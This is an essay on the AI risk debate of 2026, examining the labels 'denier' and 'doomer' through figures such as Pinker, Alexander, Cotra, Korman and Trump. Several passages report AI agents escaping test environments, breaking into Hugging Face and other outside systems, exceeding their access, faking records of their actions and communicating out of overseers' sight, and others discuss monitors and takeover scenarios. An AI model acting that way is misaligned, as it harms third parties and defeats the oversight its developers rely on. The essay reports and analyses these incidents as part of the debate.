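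Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, is a better-qualified spokesman. Lehmann (2026) interviewed him in October for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Kaplan says the public fears that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity, which he calls "complete and absolute nonsense". That answers anyone who expects machines to come alive and resent their owners, but Russell's argument doesn't involve resentment. Kaplan doesn't consider AI harmless either. He likens chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says agents are different.

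The most careful version of this argument is in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), an essay by Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford. They argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory, because it requires a machine with general intelligence that can't see when carrying out an order literally has become absurd. They think a truly general intelligence would step back and question the order, but language models can't, because they only extend a "plot" that someone else began. On this view, the incidents reveal the limits of the models' generality.

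A system can, however, be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at asking whether it should. Archer and Suhendra more or less describe such a system, and they agree that systems like this pose risks. Their account also fits the records poorly. Agents at OpenAI often explicitly questioned what they were doing, and many then did it anyway. One of Anthropic's models called off its attack once it worked out that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going.

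### Loss of control or bad security

Cotra sees the Hugging Face attack as an early form of loss of control. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes her as writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how close the attack came to a takeover, not the probability of one. She was comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, where they could tamper with its monitoring and recruit later models as the company handed more of its work to them.

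In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, written for Quillette, Zack Korman (2026) argues that talk of doom makes a mundane security problem worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. He reports that OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to a public inbox. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached personal health records. Korman argues that people who fear extinction define superintelligence as something that can get past any security control. Since security can't contain such a system by definition, they put their hopes in alignment and neglect controls that would work on the systems companies have now.

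Korman's reading explains a good deal. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but did not run them on this test. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A team had noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp their significance. OpenAI later found that running the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

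Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and denies that the models outsmarted anyone, blaming faulty test environments that old security standards would have prevented. This explanation fits Anthropic's cases much better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models had an open connection, while OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape an environment the company had tested.

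Poor security explains how the agents got out, but Cotra's reading better explains why they then attacked anyone. Nobody told them to, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although the fakes the investigators spotted were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Bad configuration can't account for a separate case in Britain. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

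Other facts fit Cotra's reading less well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they wanted power for anything else. They got in one another's way, and their activity fell off as their runs ended. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden better if they had tried to fool human investigators, which is plausible but untested.

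Part of the argument is about where a takeover would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told CBS News that people could not unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) gives the opposing view of Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could escape and run in the wild, since they need machines that essentially exist only in data centres. This is a strong objection to Coxon's scenario, but it barely applies to Cotra's, in which the agents stay in the company's data centres. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents did gain full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

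Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents and restrict their permissions, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Cotra and Korman could both support that. They disagree about whether such measures will keep working as the models improve, but neither side's answer depends on whether the models understand anything. Korman's view will look much better if the break-ins stop once companies isolate and monitor their tests properly, but it would be harder for him to explain break-ins that continue despite those precautions.

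## "Denial": when doubt about AI risk is unreasonable

Denial of AI risk, in the useful sense of the word, means continuing to reject the danger whatever the evidence. Thinking that the risk is small isn't enough to count as denial. The word describes how someone holds an opinion, so a denier's opinion may still happen to be true.

People often mistake other attitudes for denial. Someone who has studied the arguments and found them weak has reasons for her disbelief, and better arguments might change her mind. Someone else may suspend judgement because the evidence seems too thin to support any estimate. Many people who never mention the subject are not interested in it. Others spread doubts they don't hold because they profit from it. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly expressed doubt about it. The company was deceiving people, and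 any denial was more likely among those who believed it.

### A test for doubt

Three questions help tell these attitudes apart. Does the person say what would change their mind? Do they answer the other side's best argument? When one of their predictions fails, do they revise the belief behind it?

A vague answer could satisfy the first question, so Gilestro, whose essay is about machine intelligence and not risk, attaches conditions. The criterion must be testable, it must apply equally to similar cases, and the sceptic must fix it before the evidence arrives. "I'd worry if AI became truly autonomous" fails because nobody could tell when that had happened. A sceptic could instead say, "I'd worry if an agent escaped from a properly isolated test and hid this from the staff." The condition about similar cases can be applied to risk too. The Netherlands designed the sea defences of its most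 populous region for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Anyone who thinks that was money well spent can't consistently demand near-certainty before spending anything on AI safety.

One way to tell doubt from denial is to consider whether an able opponent would find much in it to answer. In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski laid out the premises behind the fear of superintelligence and attacked them, sometimes half in jest. He argued, for example, that the cleverer side doesn't always win, since Australian soldiers with machine guns had failed to defeat the emus in 1932. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Cegłowski may have lost some of those exchanges, but he was not in denial, because he gave his opponents so much to answer.

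A single quotation is rarely enough to fail someone. Journalists don't usually ask people what would change their minds, and few people volunteer it.

### Baum and the tobacco comparison

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published two papers in 2018 about the misuse of doubt. Baum explains in *October Newsletter* that one sets out the problem and the other looks for solutions. *Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool*, the paper on the problem, distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation.

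Baum takes the tobacco industry as his model. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unresolved, and that governments therefore shouldn't act. They aimed this at officials and the public, since they had little hope of persuading scientists. Other industries later used the same method to cast doubt on the science of acid rain and global warming.

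He expected it to work even better for AI. The people who know most about AI's dangers are the ones building it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also been the experts on cancer. Companies would hardly need to hire sceptics, because many computer scientists had distrusted grand predictions since their field's disappointments in the 1970s and 1980s. Climate projections rest on physics that a simple laboratory experiment can demonstrate, but AI forecasts have no comparable theory of intelligence behind them. Some AI companies also own the search engines and social networks through which people learn about the issue.

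In 2018 this was mostly a forecast. Baum thought much of the existing scepticism was honest, and cited a survey in which only two of 45 projects to build general AI dismissed the risks. Sceptics mostly didn't attack their opponents personally. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had even apologised for quoting a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump.

The tobacco comparison has two weaknesses. First, Baum defines politicised scepticism by its motive, which outsiders can seldom see. Historians know what the cigarette companies were doing because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and nothing similar exists for AI. Baum admits that he has no evidence of why the psychologist Steven Pinker plays down the danger. Second, the comparison is persuasive largely because smoking does cause cancer. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a company that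 cast doubt on it to protect its profits would have been telling the public the truth, despite its bad motive. Baum takes no side on whether the sceptics are right.

His other paper concentrates on stopping misinformation about superintelligence before it spreads, because psychological research shows that false beliefs are hard to correct. That works for claims somebody can check, but not for forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody can certify as misinformation.

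### Can there be deniers without a consensus?

Repeated studies have found that climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet, so a "climate denier" rejects a scientific finding. But prominent researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe anywhere from 0% to above 95%, and surveys of experts also find wide disagreement. Baum wrote in 2018 that no consensus existed, and thought one was less likely to form than on climate. Critics of the word "denier" conclude that it falsely implies the science is settled. The word also recalls Holocaust denial, so people who use it accuse others of bad faith before hearing their arguments.

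This is a good objection to calling someone a denier because their estimate is low, but it doesn't cover every claim in the debate. OpenAI, outside investigators and the victim all agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Someone who insists that this didn't happen is denying an established fact, whatever experts think about extinction. There would be much less confusion if people who call someone a denier said what they think that person is denying.

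A common reply to the objection is that uncertainty is a reason for caution. Baum makes this argument too, warning that it could be too late by the time anyone has proved superintelligence catastrophic. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% and some safety measure would remove a tenth of it. In a population of 8 billion, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average. If the chance were only 0.01%, removing a tenth of it would still save 80,000.

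But the same arithmetic would justify precautions against any imaginable catastrophe, however improbable, if the supposed loss were large enough. It also leaves out any harm the measure itself might do. If slowing AI in one country raised some other risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless rival, that would cancel the whole benefit. Anyone who expects this has a reason to oppose the measure, even if they take the danger seriously.

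The argument from uncertainty refutes the claim that governments should do nothing until the danger is proven. But it doesn't justify calling anyone a "denier", because denial is a fault in how people form beliefs, and the argument is about what to do.

### Futrelle's case against the "deniers"

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on 14 September 2026, David Futrelle compares that summer's break-ins to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should assume there are more. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and confirmed that they had reached RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. According to Futrelle, the researchers who found the RubyGems raid said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages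 and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

The cockroach argument was a good prediction of further break-ins. Anyone who dismissed the first attack in July as a freak accident should have changed their mind by September. But the number of break-ins can't show that they will end in extinction. To support that claim, Futrelle relies on insiders. He quotes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and mentions two more researchers who were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR with similar warnings.

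When people give up well-paid jobs over a danger, that is decent evidence that they believe in it, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability. Hubinger's own figure, more than 10% within a decade, is compatible with survival being by far the more likely outcome. Someone who reads the same reports and says 2% disagrees with Hubinger about a number and isn't a denier. Neither is Zack Korman, who accepts that the break-ins happened but blames them on poor security. Futrelle's title fits people who say that the incidents never happened or that the insiders are making it all up.

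The cockroach comparison could also become a way of avoiding contrary evidence. Cockroaches hide, so a clean kitchen doesn't prove much, and Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra's warning that future swarms of agents could cover their tracks better. She may be right, but if more break-ins are bad news and a quiet year only means the agents have learned to hide, nothing could be reassuring. Someone who takes this view would need to say what would reassure them, such as a year in which independent inspectors had full access to the companies' records and found nothing.

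### Trump's "hoax"

On the day the essay appeared, Donald Trump wrote on social media that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was alleging deliberate deception as well as predicting that these things would not happen. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put AI risk in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

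He did give reasons. He said only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The second point works against him, because people are usually more believable when they say something that could cost them money, unless they expect to gain in some less obvious way. Talk of a conspiracy also makes the view hard to refute, since every new warning can be treated as part of the plot. Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

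The posts were inconsistent. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which would mean there was something to stop.

By the standard of Etzioni's apology, doubt about AI risk had become thoroughly political. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes Trump calling opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". But the tobacco pattern fits only partly, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were asking for restraint and the president was refusing it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, was the closest match to a cigarette company. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage that day and agreed that the alarm was excessive. His financial interest is obvious, but it doesn't show that he was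 insincere.

Trump's position then shifted. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Five days later he had dinner with Dario Amodei, whom he had just accused of posing as a "perfect little angel". He told TIME (2026) that Amodei was very smart and that his views were much different from the media's portrayal. By 4 October Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the AI companies and a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

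In November, Trump told CBS that AI's dangers were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave America far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and again opposed robust regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

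The September posts are the clearest example of denial here, because they dismiss the warnings as a plot. The November position is that there is a risk but strict rules would do more harm than good. Opposing regulation this way is not denial, because people can dispute the claim with evidence. For example, the remark about China is wrong, since China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, although many of them concern political content.

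It is harder to say whether Trump changed his belief or only his tone. He said the dinner had changed his impression of Amodei, which isn't the same as learning something about AI. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a reporter began to ask him about the word "hoax" on 29 September, but the event was already winding down and staff cleared the room.

### A probability below 1%

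Imagine a researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next 30 years at 0.5%, which she gets by multiplying three estimates. She thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds a system capable of it. She gives a 10% chance that such a system would try, because developers train models on human judgements and can correct bad behaviour as they find it. She also gives a 10% chance that the attempt would succeed against people and other AI systems working to stop it.

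She can also say what would change her mind. If agents kept attacking outside systems after companies had properly isolated and monitored their tests, she would put the chance that a capable system tries at 40% instead of 10%, and her total would rise to 2%.

Her opponents fairly object that adding steps to a chain makes the product smaller, and that people tend to forget the steps are connected. A system able to overpower humanity might also be good at hiding its intentions until it could win, in which case her last two figures are both too low. She may be wrong by a factor of 50, but unlike a denier, she has shown her opponents exactly which numbers to dispute.

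A probability of exactly zero differs from a low one because no evidence can change it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, new evidence multiplies the odds a person starts with. Evidence 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would take the researcher from 0.5% to about 33%, but someone who started at 0% would stay there. The 0% in lists of p(doom) figures for Yann LeCun is probably a rounded way of saying "negligible", but anyone who meant it literally would have ruled out changing their mind, as would anyone who meant 100%.

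### Moved goalposts and postponed dates

Sceptics of machine intelligence have a reputation for moving the goalposts. Once a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, they decide that it didn't. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Gilestro finds the same habit in the study of animals. As New Caledonian crows kept doing clever things, doubters attributed their behaviour to instinct, then conditioning, then a narrow adaptation.

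Gilestro's main current example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes language models as having agency without intelligence. In 2023 Floridi supported this view partly by pointing to the models' brittleness and their failures at simple mathematics. Gilestro says that after the models improved, Floridi shifted his argument to how they work inside but kept the same conclusion. That conclusion may matter less to the debate about risk than it seems, because Floridi grants that the models have agency, and an agent that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it counts as intelligent.

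People sometimes move a goalpost because they have learned something. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue began beating the world champion in the 1990s, he admitted he had been wrong and said that chess evidently needed less thought than he had believed. Moving a goalpost is unreasonable when someone keeps their conclusion but replaces the reason for it without saying so.

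Sceptics likewise accuse people who forecast doom of picking a later date when the predicted one passes and nothing has happened. Here too, a new date can be an honest correction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, describes AI escaping human control within a few years. Later that year, Kokotajlo said openly that progress looked somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate for general AI had moved to around 2030. It would be evasive to keep moving the date without ever asking whether the reasoning behind it was wrong.

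The more confidently a forecaster predicts catastrophe, the more they should concede if it doesn't happen. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one giving a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years and the other 1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower their confidence in the first theory from 50% to about 9%. If that theory had given only a 10% chance, roughly Hubinger's figure, they should lower it only to about 48%. Modest forecasts of doom are therefore almost impossible to refute by waiting, so the people who make them need to predict something that would show up sooner.

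In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". If no swarm has tried by September 2027, he could still say that one might have been capable of it. He could remove this ambiguity by naming now the tests that such a swarm would pass, and his critics could say which of those results would worry them.

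## "Doomer": forecast, temperament and insult

People mostly use "doomer", like "denier", to describe someone else. In arguments about AI, it can mean someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, someone who has lost hope, or someone who wants to stop or slow development. Many people fit only one of these descriptions, so the word is often less informative than it seems.

### From peak oil to AI

In the 2000s, "doomer" was forum slang for a person who expected civilisation to collapse once oil ran short. Some called themselves doomers and swapped advice on surviving it. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a tired young man in a black beanie who smokes, expects nothing from life and has no particular theory of how the world will end. People in the climate debate took up this gloomier sense, and in March 2022 the New York Times used "OK Doomer"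 in a headline about campaigners who were trying to talk people out of despair.

By spring 2023 "doomer" was a common word in the AI debate. That March, Scott Alexander published an essay called "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)", although he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about one in three. His list of estimates by other worried people ran from 2% to over 90%. The writer Richard Hanania, introducing his emails with the psychologist Steven Pinker, used "doomerism" for the view he doubted and counted Pinker among the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman that November, The Economist described a split between "doomers" and "boomers", the latter stressing AI's potential for progress.

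### A forecast, a mood and a policy

As a forecast, "doomer" has no agreed threshold. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A 10% threshold would make most of that sample doomers, while a threshold at Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of above 95% would include far fewer people.

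Expecting catastrophe doesn't necessarily lead to despair. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* says that people with a high p(doom) argue there is no point in having children or planning much for the future. Some do talk like that. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity should aim to "die with dignity", and a year later he told a podcast audience that young people shouldn't expect long lives. But he has kept campaigning. In September 2026 he and two colleagues marked the first anniversary of his book with Nate Soares by giving away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

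The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman also doesn't fit the caricature of a doomer. He won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in summer 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He was very worried about extinction, and he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. By early September he was setting up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise it. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, had always worried more about climate change. He joined because he didn't know how worried about AI he ought to be, so neither "doomer" nor "denier" describes him.

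People's forecasts and temperaments do not reliably predict the policies they support. Gary Marcus thinks extinction very unlikely, yet he has called for a boycott of generative AI and a recall of agents. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and works for Anthropic, which builds the technology. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Alexander's opposition is a mistake, because anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He adds that the practical differences between himself and Alexander are smaller than they look.

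Moving from forecast to policy also requires a separate argument. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges describes a common one, that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and so the only rational response is a long or permanent ban. Gyges rejects the premise and therefore the conclusion, arguing that AI is dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and that people should manage its risks as they do those of other sciences. Someone could also accept the premise but reject the ban, for instance because they expect only careful developers to obey it.

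### What the label does in an argument

Calling people doomers makes it tempting to refute one of them and treat the rest as refuted. An objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty may leave a 10% estimate unaffected, since the two can rest on different reasoning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) met this difficulty in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* when they tried to answer the claim that their own work will destroy the world. They complained that there was no standard argument to respond to and no text that unified the safety community. This is inconvenient for critics, who may suspect that their opponents will always retreat to another version of the argument, but critics can address the problem by naming the version they are answering.

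The label also moves attention from a person's reasons to their character. If "doomer" means "gloomy person", an opponent can attribute the forecast to temperament without addressing the arguments for it. A cheerful temperament would explain a low estimate of the risk just as well.

The theorist Benjamin Noys gave "accelerationist" its modern meaning around 2010 as a criticism of thinkers who wanted to push capitalism to its limits, and some of them then adopted it. Supporters of effective accelerationism put "e/acc" next to their names on social media. The label is easy to use with pride because it describes something they want to do. "Boomer" is vaguer, since it can suggest an economic boom or an out-of-touch older person.

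Fewer people choose a name that suggests despair, but some do. Liron Shapira, who considers catastrophe likely, hosts a podcast called "Doom Debates". Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* follows an earlier "coming-out post" in which the blogger said he was no longer an AI doomer. Hundreds of people responded, and he changed his mind about one part of the argument. Somebody who had only ever heard "doomer" as an insult would probably not have written such a post.

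### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers spoke more calmly to the press than in private. By the next day the post had over 115 million views. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

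His complaint was narrower than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making that decision alone.

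Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" "Could" doesn't specify a probability, but he then gave his own figure for the next decade. The two timeframes sound alike, but "by the end of the decade" means within about four years, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036.

Fortune described the resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of such companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The September resignation was new in that a senior member of staff publicly agreed with the person who had just resigned.

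Some of the response concerned Coxon himself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) lists false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a description of him as entry-level, although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but he defends Coxon as a witness. Having worked at both companies, Coxon can say what people there believe, though his inside knowledge counts for less in judging whether those beliefs are true.

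When a claim rests on someone's word, it is reasonable to ask whether he is honest and what he stands to gain, and the unvested shares count in Coxon's favour. His politics make no difference to a claim that rests on an argument anyone can inspect.

Hubinger's critics mostly objected to the statement. Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which treats a forecast as a threat. That is an unfair reading of Hubinger's words but a fairer complaint about his employer, which is still building what he fears. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of conversation after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

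### Pinker and Alexander: is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker had doubted the extinction scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, told him that he had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in Quillette. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, and although his side won, he didn't think anyone had learned much.

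Pinker's first argument in the letter was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity of power. He said they picture a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

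Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that he needs nothing so elaborate. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually pass humans. He grants that progress must level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He also cites Pinker's own explanation, written for general readers, that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals. Alexander sees the same pattern across generations of language models, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

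Alexander has the stronger argument here, because a system doesn't have to know everything to be dangerous. Pinker's objection to omniscience addresses a stronger claim than Alexander makes. But a correlation among abilities cannot show how fast a clever system would learn things that require experiments. Unlike a mathematical proof, which needs only thought, a new weapon or factory usually needs trials that take time and may attract attention. Pinker's point about experiment is therefore a better reason to expect a slower catastrophe, with more chances to intervene, than to rule one out.

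Alexander also lists Pinker's predictions, and says Pinker started doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. A 2022 discussion covered Marcus's observation that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to manage this, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker observed that the models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Three years later an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

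The last prediction is the easiest to check. Pinker doubted that improvement would be exponential, which left room for a good deal of slower improvement. But the evaluator METR has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has grown roughly exponentially. On this measure Pinker was wrong. His record is a good reason to discount his views on what models will soon be unable to do. It bears much less on his view that a capable system need not want power.

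That view goes back to *Enlightenment Now*, where Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting something, and that nothing forces an intelligent machine to seek domination. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, reports Alexander's answer that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, by generalising wrongly from its training or finding shortcuts to a reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to fool a scorer fit this description, though they showed little sign of wanting anything beyond the test.

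Pinker also regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, since a machine that killed its suppliers would soon stop working. Alexander expects people to hand that work over to machines. They therefore disagree about industry as much as about minds. The insurance lasts as long as people run the factories and power stations, and a sceptic could check whether they still do.

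### The date in "AI 2027"

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the "race" ending of "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander co-wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In that ending, a superintelligent AI appears to be safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides the remaining humans are in the way, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones.

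Pinker notes that 2027 was about six weeks away, and that the authors had called it their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". He adds drily that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The mode of a forecast is the most likely year for the event, and the median is the year by which it has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. The forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027, so an uneventful 2027 should count little against the forecast.

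The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a forecast for the arrival of AI that can do the work of the best human researchers. In the passage Pinker quotes, extinction comes three years later, so setting the prospect of extermination beside "six weeks from now" makes the forecast sound sillier than it is. Still, the authors put their single most likely year in the title, where most readers would take it for a plain prediction.

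Kokotajlo has since moved his own estimate to a later year. Valentine, a member of the same community, had already warned about moving dates in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), suggesting that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt basically as it had in June 2025. Valentine feared that they would instead say timelines had turned out a little longer and the decisive machine was still just around the corner. A friend had compared the effect to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever while it repeats.

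The proposal is useful because Valentine made it in advance, though Valentine admits that "basically like it does today" is vague. Circumstances have also changed since June 2025, when no AI agent had broken out of a company's test to attack another company and no model had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Someone who was worried in 2025 could fairly say at the end of 2026 that Valentine's condition is unlikely to be met. If 2028 then passes without a disaster, they will still need to explain what they got wrong.

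### Is alarm counterproductive?

Pinker's September letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." In *Enlightenment Now* he had complained that writers on technological risk seldom consider the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". His evidence was a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

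The survey is weak evidence that gloomy forecasts cause people to withdraw, because people already inclined to withdraw may find such forecasts more convincing. Nearly 80% of all respondents also agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future, which means many endorsed both despair and action.

Other critics propose other mechanisms. Marcus writes that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse, although he thinks many of AI's risks are real. Korman thinks the fear leads AI companies to neglect ordinary security. Alexander himself accepts a limited version of the argument, since he thinks too many of his allies insist too loudly on stopping. Mowshowitz replies that people who quit the big companies while raising the alarm have obviously been effective.

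Alarm may have produced both action and backlash in the autumn of 2026. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and within a month President Trump had announced a federal task force on AI. In between, he called the danger a hoax. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a sudden wave of attacks on people who warn about AI.

Experiments on climate change suggest that whether alarm works depends on what it is meant to achieve. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening messages increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other kind. But no message made people put more effort into a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and several made them do less. If people respond similarly to warnings about AI,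 alarm will help spread the warnings but is unlikely to get people to do anything difficult.

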